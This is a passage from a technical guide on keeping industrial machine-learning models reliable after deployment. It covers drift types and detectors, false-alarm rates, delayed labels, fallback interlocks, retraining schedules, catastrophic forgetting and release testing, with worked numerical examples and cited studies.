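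That can conflict with other duties, such as obeying legal limits on keeping pictures of workers. Those limits are also hard to obey if nobody can delete from the ledger, and the NSA accepts that plants may have to remove older material. One solution is to store the data outside the ledger. The plant can then erase the pictures but keep their hashes, the description of the dataset and the reason for deletion. An investigator could still see which dataset a model learned from, but could no longer examine the images or repeat the training. For erasure, the NSA lists overwriting the data, erasing the drive's memory blocks, and cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key so that the encrypted data become unreadable.

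### Measured benefits

There is little evidence that these practices make systems safer. The clearest figure is in the 2021 AMLAS guidance, which cites a study of retinal images by Krause and colleagues. The same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a label than when they took a majority vote. If the new labels were used to score the model, some of this gain may reflect a fairer test rather than a better model. The result also supports only careful labelling, and only in medicine.

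Neither Abbaspour and colleagues nor the NSA reports a comparison between projects that use the life cycle, the lineage records or the ten practices and projects that do not. Paterson and colleagues cite uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace as some evidence that developers can apply it, and say that further case studies are under way. These will describe how feasible the method is rather than count accidents or missed faults.

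Some benefits of keeping records are clear without a trial. A hash will reveal a changed file, and a plant cannot withdraw the right models if it does not know which data they were trained on. It remains uncertain how often these situations arise and whether the records justify the hours spent on them. A plant can test part of this by picking an old batch of data at random and timing how long its staff take to name every model trained on it.

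## Detecting and responding to change after deployment

Even a carefully specified dataset covers a plant only as it was when engineers collected the data, so the model's accuracy can fall as the plant changes. The NSA and its partners call this loss natural and expected, but warn that it usually starts small and gets harder to correct if nobody acts.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift includes several changes that need different responses. Let x stand for the readings a model receives and y for the right answer. For a pump-fault detector, x might be an hour's vibration and temperature, and y "healthy" or "faulty". The probability of a particular x occurring together with a particular y is:

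P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) is how often those readings occur, and P(y|x) is the probability of the answer y given those readings. If P₀ stands for the training period and P₁ for the present, three things can change:

- *The inputs:* P₁(x) ≠ P₀(x), while P(y|x) stays the same. A thicker raw material makes the pumps run hot more often, but a pump with given readings is as likely to be faulty as before.
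- *The frequency of outcomes:* P₁(y) ≠ P₀(y). A poor batch of bearings makes faults more common.
- *The relation between them:* P₁(y|x) ≠ P₀(y|x). A fitter installs a lighter pump, and a vibration level that was harmless in the old one now means a worn bearing.

A changed recipe can cause all three at once. Researchers often call a change in the inputs alone virtual drift and a change in the relation real drift.

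Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) point out in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that a change in P(y) can also change P(y|x). Suppose vibration exceeds 4 mm/s in 60% of faulty hours and 3% of healthy ones. If 1% of hours are faulty, the probability that such a reading indicates a fault is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0297), or 17%. If the poor bearings raise the share of faulty hours to 5%, the probability rises to 51%, but a model fitted to the old records would still give 17%.

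An ageing sensor is harder to classify. If a thermometer starts to read 2 °C low, the process is the same, but the readings have changed, and so has the relation between a reading and the right answer. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) classes faults that alter the readings as data corruption and considers it an error to adapt the model to corrupted data. By that reasoning, the plant should repair the thermometer.

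### Measured losses of accuracy

Some of the clearest measurements come from SWaT, the water-treatment testbed described earlier. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) trained an anomaly detector on data from 2015. They set its threshold to give a false alarm on about one reading in 1,000, or roughly one every three hours. On normal data from 2017, the detector raised three or four false alarms an hour, and the same few sensors caused alarms repeatedly.

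The team then reset the threshold using the 2017 data, without changing the model. False alarms stayed rare on data from 2019, but the detector no longer found attacks effectively. A new model trained on the 2017 data had the same problem. An operator who looked only at the false-alarm rate would have thought both detectors were working. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the 2019 sensor data contain only 11 attacks and the original detector had caught just 20 of 41 in 2015.

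In *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning*, Buchberg and Nielsen (2025) used operating records from 15 wind farms, supplied by the manufacturer Vestas and running up to 2024. They modelled each turbine's normal output from wind speed and air temperature, then compared later output with the model. Of 35 turbines, 24 had clearly declined, seven had improved and four showed no significant change. Buchberg and Nielsen assume that blade erosion explains the slow declines. But they also list software updates, sensor recalibrations and replaced parts as reasons why normal behaviour changes, and Vestas had left out the event logs for confidentiality. An improvement can also hide a fault. If a software update raises output by 2% and a fault lowers it by 2%, the turbine still produces what the old model predicts.

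Researchers often study sensor ageing with a public set of 13,910 measurements of six gases. According to *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (2024), a laboratory made the measurements with 16 sensors between January 2007 and February 2011 and divided them by time into ten batches. In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), a classifier's accuracy fell from nearly 1 to between 0.85 and 0.89 when it was tested on a batch missing from its training data. Real use would be harder, because in most of these tests the training data included batches recorded after the test batch.

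Other results are harder to interpret. In *LDAC-Net* (2026), four standard models identified only 43% to 59% of samples correctly from the raw signals of a 62-channel gas sensor that drifted strongly over twelve months, but some of those errors might also occur with new sensors. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) describes a 16-month experiment in which the laboratory presented the gases in batches, so jumps in the sensors' baseline often coincide with a change of gas. A model could then score well by recognising the session rather than the gas. Testing against a reference instrument avoids this problem. At Cape Point in South Africa, *Statistical Study of Sensor Data and Investigation of ML-based Calibration Algorithms* (2025) found that calibration models for low-cost carbon dioxide sensors lost accuracy on data from March to October 2023, though their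 readings were still much more accurate than uncalibrated ones.

Well-documented public incidents involving model drift are hard to find. Companies rarely publish the error rates of models in service, and investigators of an overfill might record a failed alarm without checking whether the model behind it had drifted. The published measurements come mainly from testbeds, laboratories and anonymised company data, so they provide little evidence of how often drift endangers a working plant.

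### How drift detectors work

A drift detector compares recent data with data from a reference period, such as the one that supplied the training data. It can compare the model's inputs, its outputs or, once labels are available, its errors.

The simplest detectors are the range and physics checks described earlier, which need no statistics. Suppose a pump lifts 100 m³ of water an hour by 20 m. This takes about 5.45 kW, so a pump with an efficiency of 70% draws about 7.8 kW. If the flow meter later shows 80 m³ an hour at the same height and power, the apparent efficiency has fallen to 56%. Either the meter reads low or the pump has worn, and an engineer has to find out which.

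A two-sample test checks whether two sets of readings differ by more than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test has three steps:

- For every temperature, calculate the share of reference readings at or below it, and the same share for the recent readings.
- Find the temperature at which the two shares differ most.
- Raise an alarm if that difference exceeds a limit, which depends on the number of readings. For two sets of 200 independent readings and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.16.

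If 60% of the reference readings but only 40% of the recent ones are at or below 80 °C, the difference is at least 0.20 and the test raises an alarm.

Successive plant readings, however, are not independent. A reading every 10 seconds gives 8,640 a day, for which the formula sets a limit of 0.025. With the correlation of 0.99 used earlier, a day's readings are equivalent to roughly 43 independent ones, and the limit should be about 0.35. A test that treats every reading as independent will raise alarms over ordinary differences between days.

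The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, sorts readings into bins. If p is a bin's share of the reference readings and q its share of the recent ones, the index is:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Suppose the shares of low, middle and high temperatures move from 50/30/20% to 30/30/40%:

- Low: (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30 / 0.50) = 0.102
- Middle: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0
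- High: (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.139

The total is about 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, and a large change starts at 0.2 or 0.25, depending on the version of the rule. This shift therefore raises an alarm only under the 0.2 version. If the engineer merges the low and middle bins, the same readings give 0.196, which raises no alarm under either version.

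These thresholds are conventions, unrelated to how dangerous a change is. Suppose the share of readings above a reactor's safe temperature rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the engineer uses one bin on each side of that temperature. Overheating is now ten times as common, but the index is only 0.02. A harmless switch to a new product could easily push the index above 0.25.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test works on readings as they arrive and adds up small deviations. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds its normal mean, the test updates a sum S:

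new S = max(0, old S + z − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 keeps the sum S near zero in normal operation, and the test raises an alarm when S exceeds, for example, 5. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 per reading, so the alarm comes after about 10 readings. A simple limit at three standard deviations would take about 44 readings on average to detect the same shift, with a similar rate of false alarms. A second sum can detect downward shifts. The Page–Hinkley test is closely related.

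An adaptive-window method such as ADWIN adjusts how much history it keeps. It stores recent values, such as whether each prediction was right, and compares the older and newer parts of this window at many possible split points. If the averages differ by more than chance is likely to explain, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. For example, if a model was wrong in 5% of 800 older cases and 20% of the latest 200, ADWIN would discard the 800. The data from the changed process then become the new reference, so ADWIN soon treats a lasting fault as normal if nobody investigates it.

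### Two hundred sensors and two false alarms a day

Suppose a plant tests 200 sensors for change once a day, each at the 1% significance level. If nothing has changed, it can expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If the tests are independent, 87% of days will have at least one. If 12 real changes happen in a year and the tests detect all of them, fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. CISA and its partners recommend comparing false alarms with the base rate of true ones, and warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

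The Bonferroni correction divides the test level by the number of tests, here to 0.00005. The whole plant then has about one false alarm in 100 days, but the tests also miss more real changes. If a sensor's daily average shifts by three standard errors, the uncorrected test detects the shift on about 66% of days and the corrected one on about 14%.

Requiring alarms on two successive days is often a better compromise. It gives about one false alarm every 50 days if chance errors are independent from day to day, and catches the same shift in about 44% of two-day periods. But cold weather can affect many sensors for days, so false alarms in a real plant tend to come in clusters.

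In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms over 30 simulated days without drift. The test used census data with 14 variables and an index with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2.

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, PSI | Days with a false alarm, KS test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
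| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average index of about 9 divided by the number of new records. For 50 new records this average is 0.18, so a threshold of 0.2 is barely above what chance produces. For 5,000 it is about 0.002, and the same threshold misses many changes that are certainly real.

The low KS figures may be misleading, because the "standard" version of the test probably already included the Bonferroni correction. Singh concludes that the correction reduces false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it. Fourteen independent, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would also cause a false alarm on about half of all days.

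Fixed thresholds cause many false alarms in industry as well. *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (2026) cites a review of more than 60 patents and papers on rotating machinery, which found that most false alarms came from fixed, manually set thresholds that did not separate faults from normal variation. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) uses the plant's own history instead. Its method divides the data into windows, measures how far each differs from a baseline and collects these differences into a distribution, which shows how much variation is usual. Since the distribution keeps growing, a slow drift can come to count as usual.

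### Harmless alarms and hidden failures

A real change in the inputs may do no harm. A steel mill changes its settings for each product, which makes many sensor readings jump. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, explain that a detector can mistake this harmless change for a failure. The readings from a failing bearing can also look like those from a new product.

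In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested several detectors on artificial data in which either the inputs or the relation between inputs and outputs changed. A detector that used only the inputs missed every change in the relation. Detectors that used the model's errors found many of those changes, but also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Retraining after an alarm when only the inputs had changed used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. When the relation had changed, a model that was never retrained ended as much as 25.8 percentage points less accurate than a retrained one.

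Automatic control can hide a harmful change. Suppose the thermometer in the reactor described earlier starts to read 2 °C low. The reading drops to 78 °C, the controller closes the cooling valve a little, and the reading returns to 80 °C while the real temperature rises to 82 °C. The recorded temperatures have the same distribution as before, so no test on them will detect the fault, but a model that predicts product quality from them is now wrong. The valve position may shift slightly, and a second thermometer or a laboratory sample would reveal the error.

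The NSA's definition of drift mentions only changes in the input data. A plant that followed it literally could miss a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, although the NSA's guidance gives such a change as one of its examples and also recommends monitoring outputs.

### Late labels

Labels are the most direct evidence that a model still gives the right answers, but they often arrive late. Many process plants use soft sensors, models that estimate a quantity such as product concentration between laboratory measurements. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days. Meanwhile, biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules. Failure predictions take longer to check. If a model predicts that a pump will not fail within 30 days,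 nobody can confirm it until the 30 days have passed.

This delay in labels adds directly to the time it takes to detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In Oda's test, the detector needed 1,300 samples when labels arrived at once, 2,300 when they were 1,000 samples late and 3,300 when they were 2,000 late. The delay did not slow the detection of changed inputs, which needs no labels. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore track time separately for measures that need labels and for checks on the inputs. A plant's dashboard should do the same, or operators may mistake last month's accuracy for today's.

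A rise in a model's false-negative rate takes longer to detect when failures are rare. Suppose a plant has one pump failure a month, and the rate rises from 10% to 30%. The third missed failure will come after ten months on average. Even then, the evidence of a rise is weak, because a model with the old rate would miss at least three of ten failures about 7% of the time.

A plant can shorten the wait for labels by paying for extra ones, such as a laboratory sample every shift or an inspection of a few pumps each month. The inspectors should choose some of the pumps at random, because if they open only those the model flagged, they will not find the faulty pumps it missed.

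Getting labels promptly does not solve every problem. According to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), errors may rise only after the process has changed, and a single error figure gives little information about the cause.

### Which detector works best

Comparisons on industrial data are scarce. Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets, which were either artificial or based on recordings of insects. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM, which monitors a model's error rate, raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. The detectors generally did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones, which is a concern for industrial plants because wear and fouling are gradual.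 All ten ran with default settings, so tuning might change their ranking.

A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the model it monitors. On one of the artificial datasets, DDM raised a false alarm about once in 238,000 cases when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, but once in 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree. DDM did much worse in Oda's results than in the benchmark's overall ranking. With default settings, it raised alarms in 80% of runs in which nothing had changed.

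Oda's own detector measures changes in the inputs and in the relation separately. It made no mistakes in 40 runs on simple data, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. It needed 500 to 1,650 samples to react, while some other detectors detected strong changes within 60.

A plant has to test detectors on its own data and model. Engineers can run a detector on a past year without known changes and count the false alarms. They can then add an artificial fault, such as an offset that grows to 2 °C over a month, and measure how long the detector takes to find it. The reference and live data must come through the same software. If the data historian has compressed the reference data but the live readings are complete, the detector may report drift on its first day.

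### From an alarm to a response

Before putting the model into service, the plant should decide what an alarm will trigger. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI, and keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them.

Suppose a model chooses the reactor's target temperature from measurements of the raw material, and a detector reports that those measurements have shifted. The response could have four steps:

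- *Confirm the sensor.* A technician compares it with a second instrument or a laboratory sample and checks the calibration log and units. If the sensor is wrong, the technician repairs it, and an engineer marks the affected records so that nobody trains a model on them.
- *Limit the operating domain.* If the readings are right, engineers find out which conditions are new. When a new supplier is the cause, the model can continue to work on the old supplier's material while software blocks its use on the new one.
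- *Hand over control.* If the engineers cannot separate safe conditions from doubtful ones, a fixed target, a conventional controller or an operator replaces the model.
- *Investigate.* Engineers compare the time of the change with maintenance records, recipe changes and laboratory results, and consider whether somebody has tampered with the data. They can then decide whether to retrain.

Whether the sensor check or the handover comes first depends on what the model does. An advisory model can usually stay on, with a warning, while a technician checks the sensor. CISA and its partners urge caution with systems that control equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For these systems, the handover should come first.

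When software adapts a model automatically, a fault can go uninvestigated and stay hidden. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues warn that the software may adapt the model to a failure as if the failure were a new product. Their method still adapts the model, but it also shows an operator how much each sensor contributes to the model's answers. In their example from a simulated steel mill, the contribution of one motor current changed sign when a bearing began to fail. The operator makes the final decision, but one simulated failure is little evidence that operators would usually decide correctly.

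A limited correction can help while the plant waits for labels. The usual method for soft sensors, according to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), is to shift the model's estimates towards the latest laboratory results. The plant should cap this correction, since one that keeps growing is a sign of drift. Zong and colleagues add a language model to infer the likely cause, such as a sensor offset or a change in load, from shift logs and maintenance records. A separate program then applies a limited correction. In tests on a mineral thickener and a penicillin process, the system cut the average error by more than 20% under major shifts. If the evidence is weak, it returns to the original model's estimates. This protects the plant from a bad correction, but the original estimates may still be biased.

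Handing over to people or older equipment has its own risks. A plant that returns to manual adjustments, like those the learned controller replaced at Yokkaichi, needs someone who is available and still in practice. A conventional controller may still be set up for equipment the plant has since replaced, and it can jolt the process unless it starts from the current valve positions. CISA and its partners advise plants to include steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system in their existing safety and incident procedures. Regular practice, such as one shift a month without the model, would show whether the handover works.

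### Independent protection and its limits

Because detectors miss changes and labels arrive late, a plant also needs protection that works even when nobody knows the model is wrong. For the reactor, this could be an interlock that stops the feed at 90 °C. It has its own thermometer, logic and valve, and engineers can check its limit without training data.

Suppose bad targets from the model drive the reactor to 90 °C once a year, and the interlock fails on one in 100 demands. The reactor then overheats dangerously about once in 100 years. Showing that the model alone meets that rate would take about 300 years of operation without a failure, by the rule of three.

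Drift weakens this protection by making the interlock act more often. If the model's targets get worse and the interlock has to act 20 times a year, the same interlock allows about one dangerous event every five years. The plant should therefore count how often the interlock acts and treat a rise as a drift alarm.

An interlock also gives less protection if it shares parts with the model. If both use the same thermometer and it reads 2 °C low, an interlock set to stop the feed at 90 °C will stop it at 92 °C. Separate sensors of the same type and age may also drift together. The limit itself can become outdated. For instance, if a new raw material starts to decompose at 88 °C, the interlock will act too late even though it works as designed.

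Some protective software is itself a model that can become outdated. *BALLAST* includes a safety shield that checks control commands using a simulated copy of the plant, which no longer matches the real plant once the pumps wear. According to the paper, the copy needs retraining at about 15% drift. Retraining would take an estimated two to four days, though the paper did not measure this. A simple temperature switch needs no such retraining, but technicians still have to test it regularly.

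Interlocks cannot protect against many of a model's failures, because an interlock needs a measurable limit and a safe state to put the process in. An interlock can stop a reactor from overheating, but it cannot detect bearing wear that the model failed to flag or a crack missed in a camera inspection. These tasks need a backup such as a fixed maintenance interval or a second inspection. A plant that dropped those when it installed the model has no other way to catch the model's mistakes.

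## Retraining a model and approving the change

If a model has lost accuracy and the sensors are working properly, the plant will usually retrain the model by fitting its parameters again with newer data. The retrained model is a new model, so the old test results no longer apply. The plant therefore has to decide when to retrain, which data to use and who may approve the result.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

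A frozen model keeps the same parameters until the next approved release, while a continually learning model adjusts its parameters in service, sometimes after every reading for which it receives the right answer.

The main safety argument for freezing a model is that the model in service is the one engineers tested. A frozen model can also build up an operating record. By the rule of three, a year without a dangerous failure supports a failure rate below about one in 2,900 hours. If the model changes every week, each version runs for only 168 hours, and a week without a dangerous failure supports only a rate below one in 56 hours.

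Learning in service can also make the tank alarm sound too late. The alarm has to sound at 2.30 m to give operators 30 minutes' warning. When the plant starts running the tank at 2.2 m, a continually learning alarm moves its limit to 2.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.50 m. The false alarms stop, but operators now get only 10 minutes' warning. A frozen alarm would keep sounding, which is a nuisance but might make somebody ask whether the tank can safely run that high. Learning in service can also hide a slowly developing fault or let in poisoned data.

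The argument for continual learning is that a frozen model stays wrong until somebody replaces it. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) measured this in 3,933 simulated runs with a simple linear model. The table gives the share of correct answers after the data changed. The middle three columns are for models that stay frozen between full retrainings.

| Data | Never retrained | Retrained on an ADWIN alarm | Retrained above an error limit | Retrained on a fixed schedule | Updated after every case, no full retraining |
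|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 50.5% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| Network attacks | 28.7% | 71.2% | 75.8% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Loan defaults | 48.9% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

Full retraining did not usefully improve models that were already learning from every case. But the simulation supplied the correct label immediately after each prediction, whereas labels in a plant often arrive late. None of the data came from a plant either. Dasari tried a wind-farm dataset, which had too few separate changes to compare, and a pump dataset, on which the model was over 99.97% accurate both before and after an artificial change.

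### What can trigger retraining

The simplest approach is to retrain on a fixed schedule. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) mentions daily or weekly retraining for soft sensors in slowly drifting processes. As an alternative, it suggests retraining when a monitored measure stays above its limit for several periods in a row, so that one bad day does not trigger retraining.

In *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) applied a rule of this kind to a model at a 660 MW power plant. The model predicted the pressure drop across an air preheater, which warms combustion air with exhaust gas. Under the rule, it needed an update once its average daily error exceeded twice its test error three times in a row. A model trained in January reached that point between 7 and 10 April. The plant's data were 10-minute averages in January and 8-minute averages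 in April, so a change in data collection may have contributed to the failure.

Physical changes can trigger retraining before errors appear. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe a system that their company, Liveline Technologies, runs in car-parts factories. It manages more than 200 pairs of models, each pair a learned simulator and a controller trained on it. Once a week, software checks whether performance has fallen, equipment has changed or enough new data have accumulated. Equipment or process changes triggered 68% of retrainings, and falling performance triggered 32%. In a plant like this, the maintenance log may be more useful than a drift detector for deciding when to retrain.

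A retraining trigger should also account for the cost of a release. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the mistakes of an outdated model against the cost and risk of deploying a new one. If an outdated model wastes €2,000 of steam a week and a new release costs €10,000 to test and approve, retraining saves money only if the new model avoids that waste for more than five weeks. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) points out that retraining on a fixed schedule ignores this balance and can happen too early or too late.

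### Experiments on retraining schedules

In Dasari's simulation, fixed schedules nevertheless beat both kinds of trigger by 8.6 to 16 percentage points on the artificial data after abrupt and gradual changes. Each model could be retrained at most 5, 10 or 20 times. With the error limit, random noise triggered about 70% of the allowed retrainings before the change happened, while ADWIN missed most gradual changes. When the data switched back and forth between two patterns, the error limit came out slightly ahead, but the difference could have been due to chance.

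Other studies favour retraining in response to a trigger. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which forecasts demand for computing capacity, retraining when a detector found drift, instead of monthly, halved the number of retrainings and made little difference to accuracy on most machines. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), software learns when to update the model, allowing for labels that arrive late. A cautious version did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. The best trigger probably depends on how noisy the errors are and how many releases the plant can handle.

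The most relevant industrial test comes from the chemicals maker Merck. In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026) used five years of records, about 1,200 batches, to predict the quality of a chemical for chip-making. They compared no retraining with retraining at intervals ranging from every five batches to every 100, or about every ten days to every seven months at three or four batches a week.

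Retraining every five batches worked best. After a supplier moved production to another site, it roughly halved the number of moderate errors, which are between a quarter and half of the range that the plant's control limits allow, and cut larger errors by 25% to 30%. Gains were smaller when the process drifted slowly. The paper elsewhere reports a reduction of about 80% in out-of-range predictions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

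Gao and colleagues advise against readjusting the model's settings at each retraining because that takes 40% to 60% more computing time. However, readjusting them reduced the largest errors by a further 10 to 20 percentage points, so a plant where those errors matter most might well accept the extra time.

Even with frequent retraining, the model's single-number predictions identified only 1.9% of the batches that fell outside the control limits. When the team used a range of likely values instead, the share rose to over 80%, presumably with more false alarms.

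Updating a model more often is not always worth the effort. In *Adapting to Change* (2025), a study of models that predict how buildings heat up and cool down, monthly updates worked best, but updates every two months did nearly as well.

Approval time also limits how often a model can be retrained. In Dasari's simulation, no retraining could start while another was in progress. With a retraining due every 500 steps and a delay of 520 steps before each new model took effect, the simulation skipped every other retraining. A plant that plans monthly releases but needs six weeks to approve each one would likewise miss half of them.

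### Choosing and combining the data

Developers can retrain a model on a sliding window of data, which drops the oldest records as new ones arrive, or on a growing set that keeps every record. At Merck, both worked about equally well after the supplier's move, but the growing set gave steadier results during slow drift. With a sliding window of 100 batches and retraining every 100 batches, some kinds of error became up to 40% more common than with no retraining.

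Old records can also be misleading, such as those from a pump that has since been replaced with a lighter one. A sensible rule is to keep old records of conditions that can return, such as winter or start-up, and to leave out records from equipment that has been removed, records from periods when a sensor was faulty, and recent records whose labels nobody can confirm yet.

*Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) notes that new data have more influence when the dataset is small. Five faulty batches make up 20% of a set of 25 but 0.5% of a set of 1,000.

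Liveline's software checks each package of data before training. A package needs at least 1,000 samples, and at least 20% of its samples must remain after the software removes outliers. The software also compares the middle half of the readings with the product's specification. If the specification allows 78 to 82 °C and the middle half lies between 79 and 81 °C, the overlap is 2 of the 4 degrees, or 0.5. The overlap must fall between a minimum and a maximum, so that the data include both good production and production near the limits. These checks reject 8% to 12% of packages.

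Data from a better controller can fail this check. If the middle half of the temperatures narrows to between 79.8 and 80.2 °C, the overlap drops to 0.1, which may be below the minimum. Gu and colleagues warn that the thresholds need regular review, or the software may silently reject valid data as specifications change.

### How a model loses earlier skills

Training on new data can overwrite what a neural network learned from old data, because the same parameters serve both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Average accuracy may not reveal it, as in this invented test of a fault detector:

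| Condition | Test cases | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 900 | 810 (90%) | 855 (95%) |
| Start-up | 100 | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 890 (89%) | 905 (90.5%) |

A retrained model can be better on average than the old one but no better than chance during start-up. This can easily happen if the new data come from three months without a start-up.

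The most direct remedy is replay, in which developers mix stored examples of every important condition into each round of training. They can also penalise large changes to the parameters, or update only the network's last layer. A separate model for start-up avoids the conflict, but the plant then has to switch models at the right moment.

Ashraf and colleagues compared three ways to update the power plant's model. With data in 5-day batches, updating only the last layer gave the lowest error (0.040), although in the text they preferred an ensemble of models (0.056). With 8-day batches, updating every layer gave the lowest error (0.038), about the same as the original model's test error. They tested the updated models only on the rest of April, so the results do not show how much accuracy each had lost on the January data.

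### When a repair hides the failure

A model that prevents failures also changes the data from which its successor will learn. Suppose a plant has 1,000 pumps, of which 100 would fail this year without repairs. Ninety of these vibrate strongly beforehand, as do ten healthy pumps. The model flags all 100 vibrating pumps, and technicians repair them. If the maintenance records then list the repaired pumps as "no failure", the next training set looks like this:

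| Warning sign | Pumps | Would have failed | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong vibration | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| None | 900 | 10 | 10 |

In these records, vibrating pumps never fail and quiet ones fail in 1.1% of cases. A model retrained on them will learn that strong vibration is harmless, or even a good sign. A test with the same labels would support that conclusion, because the old model would seem to have raised 100 false alarms and missed all ten failures. This apparent fall in accuracy could itself trigger the retraining. Once the new model is in service, nobody will repair the 90 pumps, and they will fail.

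To prevent this, the plant first has to record its interventions. Each work order should link the repair to the alarm that prompted it and give the outcome as "repaired, result unknown". This removes the false labels, but if developers then leave out the repaired pumps, no vibrating pumps remain in the data and the next model cannot learn what vibration means.

Inspecting the removed parts can restore most of the missing labels. A technician opens each bearing and grades its damage on a written scale, preferably without knowing what the model predicted. In this example, the technician would find 90 worn bearings and 10 sound ones. But the inspection cannot show when a worn bearing would have failed, and one with a small pit might have run for another year.

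Survival analysis is a branch of statistics that can use incomplete histories, such as those of patients who leave a medical study early. A pump repaired after 400 days counts as having lasted at least 400 days. The usual methods assume that the repaired pumps would have lasted as long as similar pumps left in service. That assumption fails here because technicians repaired every vibrating pump and left none for comparison.

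A plant can create that comparison by leaving a few randomly chosen flagged pumps in service. If it leaves 10 of the 100 and nine fail, the estimate is 90 failures among all 100, because each pump left in service represents ten. The estimate is rough with so few pumps, and the method is acceptable only where a spare takes over automatically and a failure cannot hurt anyone. For other pumps, developers can keep using records from before the model was introduced. Pumps whose repair had to wait for parts may also help, but planners tend to postpone the repairs that look least urgent, so these pumps may be healthier than the rest.

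### Testing and releasing a new version

A release procedure has to catch forgetting, bad labels and mistakes in the new data before the model affects the plant. It could have six steps:

- *Run a protected reference test.* The people who train the model should not have access to the test data. One part stays the same, so that versions are comparable, and includes rare conditions and past failures. Another part is recent. The plant has to renew the test from time to time because repeated use wears it out.
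- *Report results by machine and condition.* Each important condition has its own minimum score, set before the test. A limit of 75% for start-up would have stopped the forgetful detector.
- *Compare the new model with the last version and the original.* If each release may catch one percentage point fewer faults than the last, ten releases can lose ten points without failing a single comparison.
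- *Run the model without control.* In this shadow trial, the new model receives live data but nobody acts on its output. Engineers investigate the cases in which the two models disagree, perhaps 15 hours out of 2,000.
- *Release it in stages.* The plant starts with one machine that has a spare, and decides beforehand what result would stop the release.
- *Keep a way back.* The plant stores the old model with its scaling, alarm limits and software, and practises restoring them together.

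A shadow trial is a good way to find practical faults, such as a signal that arrives late or in the wrong unit. It gives weak evidence about missed failures, because a pump may not fail during the trial. It also cannot show how a process would respond to a controller's new settings. CISA and its partners recommend starting on test equipment, then moving to realistic setups with real hardware before any trial in production.

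Rolling back to the previous model is safe only if that model still suits the plant. If a new raw material prompted the retraining, the previous model may be worse than no model at all. Liveline therefore runs a conventional controller in parallel, which takes over if the learned controller is unavailable or produces settings outside the allowed range.

Liveline's tests passed 78% of its retrained models and rejected the rest. Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents due to the learned controllers since 2023, though these are the supplier's own figures. A new model replaces the old one only if it scores better on aggregate measures and reaches fixed minimum scores. A model that performs poorly under conditions the old one handled well could still pass, unless the minimum scores also apply to individual conditions. The software also trains several candidates and keeps the one with the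 best test score, so a further test on unused data would give a fairer estimate of its performance.

Half of a new controller's score depends on how closely it follows the settings that operators already use. When Liveline removed this part of the score for six months at one factory, operators overrode 23% of the new controllers, even though these had met every accuracy requirement. The sample was only 15 controllers. The rule also penalises a new controller whose settings are better than the operators'.

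### Evidence to renew after a change of data

If only the data have changed, it is tempting to treat the release as a minor update. The NSA and its partners advise otherwise, stating that verification and validation are necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model. Some evidence does survive:

| Evidence | After a change of data alone |
|---|---|
| Code review and response time | Still valid if the code, model size and hardware are the same |
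| Hazard analysis | Review it, and repeat it if the data reflect new equipment, materials or tasks |
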